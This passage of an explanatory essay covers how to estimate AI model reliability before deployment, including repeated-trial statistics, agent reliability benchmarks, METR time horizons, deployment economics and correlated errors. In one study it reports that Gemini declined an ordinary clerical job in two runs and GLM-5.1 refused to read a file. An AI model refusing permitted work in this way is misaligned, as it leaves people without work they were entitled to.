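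Gekhman and colleagues hope developers will learn to bring out the knowledge models now fail to express. In their experiment, accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the probe's candidates had always included the correct answer. Liu and colleagues see their orbit models as evidence that simple design choices can push a general-purpose system towards the underlying laws of a subject.

If researchers found that a model used a sound general procedure, they could reasonably expect it to work on untested cases. So far, they have come closest to finding such a procedure where they could compare the model with a complete description of the subject, such as a street map or the law of gravity. Both orbit studies acknowledge that their methods require the tester to specify what to look for. No complete description exists for diagnosing patients or advising on contracts, and researchers do not yet have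 an internal measure that can establish that a model understands such a subject.

Using a probe only to catch a model's errors is more realistic. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could train a probe on past cases with known diagnoses, then count how many of the model's errors the probe catches in new cases. The hospital wouldn't need to know why the probe works, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of patients changed. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually receives only text, so it would depend on the developer to run the probe and report the results honestly.

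## Estimating reliability before deployment

A hospital that receives only text from a model may never establish whether the model understands medicine, but it can estimate how often the model will fail on the hospital's own cases. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that such prediction is a core purpose of testing, because calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will do acceptably on new cases. An average score is a poor basis for that prediction.

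### What an average leaves out

Two systems can both average 90% on the same tasks but differ in how consistently they succeed. System A has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. System B always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. If each system tries every task eight times, A should succeed on all eight attempts for about 43% of the tasks (0.9⁸), compared with 90% for B.

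Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If p is the system's success rate on a task, then:

pass^k = average of pᵏ across tasks

For any system that averages 90%, pass^8 lies between 43%, when the failures are spread evenly over the tasks, and 90%, when some tasks always fail and the rest never do. Running each task once can't narrow that range, because A and B would both get about nine tasks in ten right. Running each task eight times would distinguish them, because A would fail most tasks at least once, while B would fail a tenth of them every time and never fail the rest.

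Which system is better depends on the work. If a firm can identify the tasks B always fails, it can give those to its staff and rely on B for the rest. It can't do that with A, which could fail on any task. But A's errors come from variance, so asking again will usually correct them, while B's come from bias and will recur.

### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

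(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 trials without a failure, or 1% after 300. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

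Few buyers can run a test this large. If a nurse takes two minutes to check an answer, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours. A clinic with 100 suitable cases a day would need 300 days to collect that many, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. The checking also has to be accurate. If the nurse notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The trials must also be independent and come from the real workload. A tester who runs 300 tasks 100 times each has 30,000 results, but a persistent error shows up in all 100 runs of a task or in none. The test amounts to only 300 trials for such errors, and a clean record shows only that they affect fewer than 1% of tasks. A random sample may also include too few rare cases. If one patient in 100 is a child, a random sample of 30,000 cases includes about 300 children. A clean record would put the overall failure rate below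 1 in 10,000, but the failure rate for children could still be 1%.

Reliability is even harder to demonstrate by testing in some other fields. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that a system meets this target by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. The regulator therefore also requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and engineers analyse in advance how a system can fail and how likely each failure is. Nobody can yet do a comparable analysis for a language model, because nobody can read the procedure it follows.

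### When the tasks or the model change

A failure rate describes one system on one mix of cases. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones. If 1% of requests are unusual, it fails on about 0.15% of all requests. If a new group of customers raises the unusual share to 10%, it fails on 0.59%, about four times as often, though the model hasn't changed.

When the model is updated, the old trials no longer apply, even though the cases stay the same. Rerunning a few hundred of them may reveal a serious new fault, but it can't restore the earlier level of assurance. If a system passed 30,000 trials before an update and 300 afterwards, the results show only that the current version fails less than 1% of the time.

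Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions. They think AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system, currently lack all three. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that no one listed when it was designed, and the software around it keeps changing.

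This objection is strongest for a general assistant. A firm that uses a model to sort one kind of invoice can define failure and estimate a failure rate from a sample of last month's invoices. It needs to repeat the estimate when the invoices or the software change.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

For the more open-ended agents, Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 measures, grouped under four headings that they took from safety engineering:

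| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a Brier score that reflects both |
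| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The consistency of an agent's outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System A would score 0.64 and system B would score 1. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

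The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers kept safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

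Each agent did every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Much of the remaining variation therefore came from sources such as rounding and server load. In further runs, the team reworded each request in five ways, including typos and abbreviations, changed the format of the data, and caused errors in about a fifth of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

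Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often succeeded at a task in some runs and failed at it in others. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

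Most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They were also better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right, and some were worse.

The contrast between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the team measures reliability. An agent that succeeds on each task 10% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.64, because it fails so regularly. If its success rate rises to 50%, its consistency falls to 0. At 90%, its consistency is 0.64 again, even though the agent is far more useful than it was at 10%. Two of the three robustness measures were also close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise.

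Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway by pointing out that this holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. Below that level, two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as systems A and B do. This is a good reason to report consistency alongside accuracy, but a weaker one for treating a flat consistency score as a lack of progress. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and other software might give different results.

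### Failures that a single run can miss

Repeated runs can also reveal failures that have little to do with the task's difficulty. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave 12 models a clerical job from medical education. Each model received a 60-question endocrinology exam and had to record eight facts about each question in a table, such as its type, its score, its chapter and the knowledge it tested. The models didn't have to answer the questions. The team ran the job three times on the ordinary web version of each product and counted a question as successful only if all eight entries were right.

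GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in the runs they completed, but each failed at least one of its three runs. GLM-5.1 refused to read the file in one run, Kimi K2.6 reached its tool-use limit in one, and Gemini declined the job in two, describing itself as only a language model. With failed runs counted as zero, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7% and Gemini scored 33.3%.

The team argues that these three would have ranked among the best models on a single run, but that is true only if the run was good. That would have happened two times in three for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and one time in three for Gemini. Someone who tried Gemini once would more likely have seen it fail and wrongly concluded that it couldn't do the job.

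Three runs are enough to show that a product sometimes fails, but not how often. One failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in everything correctly in all three runs, and even that leaves open a chance of up to 63% that any given run would fail. (With so few trials the 3/n rule is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

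Some of the causes were in the product around the model, such as a time limit on the server, and better instructions wouldn't have removed them. A hospital using the same model through different software might avoid these causes but encounter others, so it should test the product it intends to use.

Repeating the task did not reveal every fault. GPT-5.5 completed all three runs, but it shortened the descriptions of what each question tested, and only 25.6% of its rows were fully correct. Comparing the runs with one another would not have exposed the missing detail, because they were similarly incomplete.

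*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports a clearer case of stable error. Riasat gave three models a table of genes with statistics for each and asked them to select genes by stated criteria. When asked to choose 20 borderline genes, GPT-5.2 gave the same list in all ten runs, but only about five of those genes were on the list produced by the statistical software. Gemini 3 matched the software's list exactly.

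In a ranking task, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names in every run that were not in the table. It also scored zero on the simplest task, which the other two models did perfectly, so it may not have received or read the table properly. That would still have been a failure for a laboratory relying on it. The laboratory would have missed the failure if it had trusted the output because ten runs gave identical lists, but would have caught it by checking each name against the table.

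### What a higher success rate costs

A buyer who wants fewer failures can give a model easier work. METR, which evaluates AI models, has measured how much easier the work must be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people take to do the task, not the time the model takes.

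Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the procedure. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the human time for a task and β sets how quickly success falls with length, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

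When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The chance is higher for shorter tasks, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which it reaches 80%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A buyer who could accept only one failure in five, rather than one in two, would therefore have to choose tasks about a tenth as long. The two horizons give a β of 0.58, which implies a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

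The 7-second figure can't be taken literally, because it assumes the curve keeps its shape far beyond the points that determine it. There is already evidence that the curve fits shorter tasks poorly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls within that range. If its success rate is close to 80% across the range, a small change in the results could move the horizon by many minutes.

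An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model fails each 27-minute task one time in five or always fails the same fifth of them.

These measurements became harder as models improved. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. In April, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed too few tasks for METR to establish an upper limit.

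The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, examined the effect of treating them as exact. Some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, and others had none, so METR had to estimate their length. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 5-hour horizon might really be about 2 hours or 11.5 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more dependable than any one model's horizon, which is the figure a buyer needs.

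Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

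### Predicting success on a new task

METR's curve is a simple way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task that no one has tried it on. Its only information about the task is how long a person would need. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works out difficulty from the test results instead:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is 2 units above difficulty, the chance is 88% with a = 1 and 98% with a = 2. A program fits θ, a and b to a large table of which models got which questions right. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task in place of b.

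Once the questions have values for a and b, a tester can estimate a new model's ability from its answers to a modest number of them and predict its results on the rest. But the difficulty of a buyer's own task is unknown until several models have tried it. Fithian combined the two methods by using the table of results to learn how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI systems. The human time is then enough to place a new task on the difficulty scale. The resulting horizons predicted held-out results better than the usual horizons did. However, those results came from the same collection of tasks, and predicting results on a different kind of work is harder.

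A single ability score also poorly describes a model that summarises contracts well but misreads gauges. If the two tasks are equally difficult on average across models, the formula gives this model the same chance of success at both.

Other researchers therefore describe each task by several kinds of demand. The main example is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced. ADeLe's first version, described in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), applies 18 written scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Each scale measures how much of one kind of thinking or knowledge a question requires, from 0 for a negligible demand to 5+ for a demand that exceeds the hardest example on the scale. Language models assign the 289,944 ratings, which would be too much work for people.

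Testers can then run a model on the questions and find the level of each demand at which it starts to fail. Burden illustrates the advantage over an average score with a system that solves mazes. A score of 80% might mean only that most of the mazes were easy. The size of the largest maze it can reliably solve is a property of the system, so in principle it stays the same if the tester adds a hundred easy mazes.

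To predict success on a particular task, researchers train a second model, called an assessor. It learns from the first model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure. A simple version multiplies each of the 18 ratings by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of success. To use it, a firm would rate a new request on the same scales and enter the ratings into the assessor before deciding whether to send the request to the model.

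An assessor can be trained on the wording of the request, or on a record of the steps an agent took, instead of on demand ratings. Rabanser and colleagues note that such predictors need labeled examples and must be trained for each model, so they asked the agents for their confidence instead.

Even an imperfect assessor can be useful. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests, and the 20% of requests that the assessor scores as riskiest contain 60% of the failures. If staff handle those requests, the model's failure rate on the rest falls to 2.5%.

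The ratings also leave out some causes of error. Two wordings of a question make the same demands, so an assessor given only the ratings will predict the same chance of success for both, even when the model gets one right and the other wrong. An assessor also relies heavily on assumptions about how demands combine, because six levels on each of 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, and 16,108 questions can cover very few of them. A firm whose requests combine demands in an unusual way will get a prediction based mostly on questions unlike its own.

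Predictions of this kind tend to become less accurate when the work changes, as the agents' own confidence shows. On GAIA, stated confidence matched success fairly well, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident. On τ-bench, which tests customer service, nearly all the agents were badly overconfident, and for most of them, keeping only the high-confidence tasks worked no better than keeping tasks at random. A firm that had used tasks like GAIA's to set a safe confidence threshold would have had no protection in customer service.

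Time horizons seem to have a similar problem outside METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained and easy to mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on these horizons with figures that OpenAI published about its own work. He finds that the real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time are far shorter than forecast, and that their length grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. Some of the difference may come from the forecasts, which extend METR's trend beyond what METR measured. But we would also expect a difference if real work is less tidy than METR's tasks.

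A buyer can check for this before relying on an assessor. A hospital with marked results from ten departments could fit the assessor on nine of them, test how well it predicts the model's errors in the tenth, and repeat this with each department left out in turn. If the predictions are much worse for the omitted department than for new cases in the other nine, the hospital should collect and mark cases from any eleventh department before using the model there.

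## How unknown reliability changes the decision to deploy

A firm can't decide whether to use a model from its failure rate alone. It also needs to know how much harm a failure would do. An error rate of one in twenty may be acceptable when the model suggests headlines but far too high when it pays invoices.

Let v be the value of a right result, L the loss from a wrong one, and p the model's accuracy. If nobody checks the work, the average gain per task is:

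pv − (1 − p)L

The expected value of using the model is positive only if p, the probability that a result is right, is greater than L/(v + L), where v is the value of a right result and L is the loss from a wrong one. Suppose a firm uses a model to process invoices, and each right result is worth $20 while each wrong one costs $500. The model has to be right more than 500/520 of the time, or 96.2%. At 95% accuracy, right results bring in an average of $19 a task and wrong ones cost an average of $25. The firm loses $6 a task and would do better without the model.

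If an employee checks each result at a cost of $5 and catches 80% of the errors, only 1% of results are wrong and undetected. Those errors cost an average of $5 a task, so the firm gains 19 − 5 − 5 = $9 a task. This assumes that a caught error costs nothing more and that the employee never rejects a correct result. But people can miss many of a model's errors, and the firm would still lose money if the employee caught fewer than 44% of them.

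The firm may not know the model's accuracy on its own invoices. The same sums give these gains per task:

| True accuracy | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | −$21.60 | $5.40 |
| 95% | −$6.00 | $9.00 |
| 98% | $9.60 | $12.60 |
| 99.9% | $19.48 | $14.88 |

If the firm thinks 92% and 98% equally likely, it expects to lose $6 without checks, the same as if it knew the accuracy was 95%. But unchecked use could be a much better or much worse decision than the firm thinks. Checking reduces this risk because it lowers the value of each percentage point of accuracy from $5.20 a task to $1.20. The firm gains from checked use at either accuracy, so it can go ahead with it without settling which is right.

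Checks stop being worthwhile once the model is accurate enough. A check costs $5 and saves $400 (80% of $500) whenever there is an error, so it pays for itself only if the model is wrong on more than 1.25% of tasks.

### What it is worth to know where the errors are

An accuracy of 95% may be an average of very different rates. Suppose the model is right on 99.9% of invoices from regular suppliers and 90.1% of the others, and that each group is half of the total. If the firm can tell the groups apart, it can leave the first unchecked and gain $19.48 per invoice, and check the second and gain $3.12 per invoice. The average gain is $11.30, compared with $9 when the firm checks everything. If the firm had no one to check invoices, it could still use the model only for regular suppliers and make $9.74 per invoice received.

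The extra $2.30 depends on sorting the invoices accurately, because the firm loses an average of $31.48 on each invoice from the harder group that it leaves unchecked. If the firm puts a tenth of each group in the wrong pile, its average gain falls to $9.34. If it misplaces more than about 12%, it would do better to check everything.

A firm that starts by checking every result can, with little extra work, learn which kinds of invoice have the most errors. It only has to record the kind of invoice each time the employee finds an error. The recorded error rates will be too low, because she misses some errors, and they may be misleading if she misses more on some kinds of invoice than on others.

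### A model of scattered knowledge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats an AI's uneven ability as a problem of missing information. A user cares whether the AI will be right on the task at hand, but usually sees only a measure of its average quality.

Gans represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a number as its correct answer, and this number wanders randomly along the line, so that two tasks tend to have more different answers the further apart they are. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points. For a task x between two known points a and b, it draws a straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is:

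σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

If the known points are 6 units apart, the error is 0 at each end and 1.5 in the middle. The average error over the gap is 1, and in general it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Using the AI on task x is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q to the user, where σ²(x) is the AI's error on that task and q is the error at which the AI becomes no better than the alternative. Not using it is worth 0. The threshold q is small when mistakes are harmful or hard to detect. A user who can't see the error on each task must use the AI for all tasks or none, and should adopt it only if the average error is no greater than q.

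That average is larger than the typical gap. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average length of the span she is on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she considers an average above 6 metres unsafe, she should stay off, even though an engineer using the 5-metre average would tell her the bridge was safe. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox.

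When the known points are scattered at random with an average density of λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ. The average error is one-sixth of that, so the user should adopt the AI if:

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who judged the AI by its average gap would expect half as much error and would adopt it too early.

If the user could see the error on each task, she could use the AI where it was reliable and avoid it elsewhere. Gans's formulas imply that when blind adoption just breaks even, an informed user gets about 34% of the value of an AI that never made mistakes. If the density of knowledge then doubles, the blind user gets 50% of that value and the informed user 55%. A confidence signal is therefore most valuable when the AI is not yet good enough to use on everything.

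### Why better models can still be uneven

In the bridge example, doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scale makes an AI more reliable overall without changing the pattern of its unevenness, and suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures continue as benchmark scores rise.

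The unevenness that survives is only relative, however. Someone who worried only about spans longer than 6 metres need not worry about a 4-metre span. At the point where blind adoption breaks even, Gans's formulas put the error above the user's tolerance on about 39% of tasks. Doubling the density of knowledge reduces this to about 12%, and doubling it again reduces it to 1%. Unacceptable errors therefore become much rarer if the work stays the same, but they may not if firms give each better model work where mistakes are more serious, because the tolerance q then falls as the density λ rises.

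Developers can also make a model's knowledge more even by adding to it where it is thinnest. Suppose that knowledge is like the supports of a footbridge with one 8-metre span and one 2-metre span. Averaged over the length of the bridge, the span under a walker is 6.8 metres long. A new support in the middle of the 8-metre span reduces that average to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6. But on a benchmark with one question for each gap, either change would raise the score by the same amount, so a developer who wanted a higher score would have no reason to choose the larger gap.

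Users may also fail to notice when a weakness is gone. Gans points out that people learn to avoid tasks an AI does badly, and then don't find out that a later version does them well. A factory that stopped using a model to read gauges in 2025 would have to test a later version on gauges to find out whether it had improved.

### When the assumptions fail

The claim that users encounter twice as much error as a benchmark shows assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line and that the benchmark has one question from each gap. Gans acknowledges that the difference would disappear if the benchmark's questions were distributed like users' tasks. If users mostly make common requests, and training data cover those well, users may encounter fewer errors than the benchmark shows.

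The factor of two also comes from assuming that knowledge is scattered completely at random. The difference would disappear if knowledge were evenly spaced and grow if it were tightly clustered.

The picture of a line leaves out some of the failures that make language models hard to predict. In it, an AI is always right at the points it knows, whereas a language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it or asks again. Measuring error as a distance also suits an estimate of a house price better than a diagnosis, where a nearly right answer may be as harmful as any other wrong one. Gans presents the line as a simplification, and the argument about exposure doesn't depend on it, but the specific numbers do, so a firm shouldn't use them to forecast its own losses.

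The second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), makes the point more generally. An organisation's losses exceed what the benchmark implies exactly when the tasks it most often gives the AI are those the AI handles worst. For example, a model that gets 98% of contract questions and 70% of gauge readings right would score 92.4% on a benchmark with four contract questions for every gauge reading. A factory whose requests are 70% gauge readings and 30% contract questions would get 78.4% accuracy, while a law firm that only asks about contracts would get 98%. Neither could work out its own accuracy from the single score. Gans therefore recommends that providers report results by type of task, so that buyers can reweight them, and analyses when it is worthwhile for an organisation to audit its own mix of tasks before committing to a model.

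Reweighting works only if the categories capture the differences that affect how well the model performs. The factory would still get a misleading figure if the benchmark's gauges had plain dials and the factory's gauges had Roman numerals.

### What it costs to check

So far the check has cost $5, a quarter of the value of the task, but real costs vary enormously. If a program has good tests, a computer can run them in seconds for almost nothing. Software can also verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But tests may cover too few cases or, like some of those in SWE-bench Verified, reject correct programs. A formal proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one the mathematician wanted, so somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem, though that is much less work than reading the proof.

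At the other extreme, checking means doing the work again. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case cited in a memo exists, but she has to repeat the search to confirm that the memo has missed no important case. Similarly, a doctor must read a patient's records to check a summary of them for omissions.

When checking costs that much, the model may save nothing. In the invoice example, checked use at 95% accuracy yields $14 a task before the cost of the check. Suppose an employee could do the job herself for $12 with 99% accuracy, which would yield 19.80 − 5 − 12 = $2.80. If checking the model's work also takes $12 of her time, the firm makes only $2 and would do better without the model. Even if the model is free, it is worth using only when the check costs less than $11.20.

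### More code and the same reviewers

Software offers the best evidence on what happens when a model produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

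Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

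The company didn't reverse more of its changes as a result. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that counting reversals and quick fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. If the loss from a bad change takes a year to appear, the company has saved on checking without yet knowing how much it will lose as a result.

The study is weaker evidence of how much of the extra output AI caused. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. The study compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes lasting differences between developers, but if someone adopted AI and responded to the target in the same month, it can't separate the two effects.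 Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest weren't significant at the usual 5% level. The changes in review are trends at one company that had unlimited AI budgets and began sending some pull requests through automatic approval, so they can't show how AI would affect review under a different policy.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that adopting all the AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, increased commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total usage.

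They attribute the pattern to human work that AI has not sped up, including review. In their economic model, code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two contribute equally at some stage, doubling the code without adding human effort raises the stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

Here too, developers chose when to adopt AI, so the increase could have come from people adopting it just as they got busy. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and found only very small effects when they applied the method to tools that didn't use AI. This makes it less likely that this timing explains the whole increase, though it can't exclude that for AI tools in particular. The data also don't show that review held releases back. The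 researchers estimated the elasticity by fitting the model to the shrinking effects, but the effects would shrink in the same way if developers had few ideas worth releasing, or if each release contained more.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated a much smaller increase in quarterly code contributions, 3.6%, after using a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions by 160,097 developers. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because the 3.6% is the effect of the AI use detected across all those developers, while the 180% applies to people who adopted the most capable tools.

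Studies of open projects agree that much AI-written code gets little human attention, but disagree about the reason. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and AI-written ones were reviewed less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people more than a general willingness to trust AI.

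Having AI do the reviewing doesn't remove the work of checking either. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of review volume. But they are correlations, and the interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they already have too much to review.

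### Errors that many users share

An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. If both misunderstand a concept in the same way, the review adds little, and the reviewer's catch rate on human mistakes will overstate how many of the AI's mistakes it catches. Similarly, two doctors who consult the same model may take their agreement as confirmation when both are relying on the same mistake.

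Shared errors can make widespread failure more likely even when the average number of errors falls. Suppose 100 clerks each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a new tax rule. On average five get it wrong, and the chance that more than 15 do is below one in 10,000. Now suppose they all rely on a model that has a 4% chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of wrong clerks falls to four, but there is a 4% chance that all 100 are wrong.

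The dependence doesn't have to be total. For n tasks with an error rate e and a correlation r between any two errors, the variance of the number of errors is:

n × e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

A firm that runs 10,000 tasks a month at a 5% error rate should expect 500 errors, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the errors are independent. A pairwise correlation of only 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation to about 219. The break-even calculation leaves out this added risk because it treats every error as costing $500, even though a firm that can absorb 500 errors in a month may not survive 1,000.

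*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) gives figures for this effect when one AI system standardises the inputs to an organisation's decisions. When nobody manages how staff use the system, the average error shrinks by 38%, but losses in the worst quarters grow by 56%. The direction of these changes follows from the arithmetic above, but their sizes would depend on how closely an organisation's decisions resemble one another, so a bank shouldn't treat 56% as a forecast of its own losses.

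Shared errors are at least easier to correct. Once someone finds the misread tax rule, the firm can fix it for all 100 clerks by adding one line to the prompt. If the clerks had made their mistakes independently, the firm would have to find and retrain each mistaken clerk. But someone has to notice the shared error first, which is less likely if everyone who might notice it relies on the same model.

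### The comparison with hiring people

One argument for deploying a model without proof that it understands its work is that no employee meets that standard. Employers hire an accountant based on exams, references and an interview, none of which proves that she understands accounting, and then judge her by her work. On this view, a good record on the job should be enough for a model too.

*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) defends the related position that people need not be able to explain a system's internal workings if they can check its outputs independently. It adds that an explanation would not be sufficient without a defined scope, monitoring and someone accountable for the use. This fits the arithmetic, which does not depend on how the model reaches its answers. In one respect models are easier to assess than people, because a firm can test a model on thousands of old invoices before relying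 on it, and no job applicant would agree to such a long test.

The comparison is weakest when an employer uses a past record to predict performance on unfamiliar work. An accountant who has handled 500 ordinary invoices well can probably handle one in an unfamiliar layout, and if she can't, she will probably ask. A model with the same record may fail on the new layout and still give a confident answer. Its record therefore supports a narrower conclusion, about invoices like those it has already processed.

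The number of cases a model handles also matters. An accountant who misunderstands a rule gets her own cases wrong, and a colleague may notice. A model can apply the same misunderstanding to every invoice at every firm that uses it before anyone compares results.

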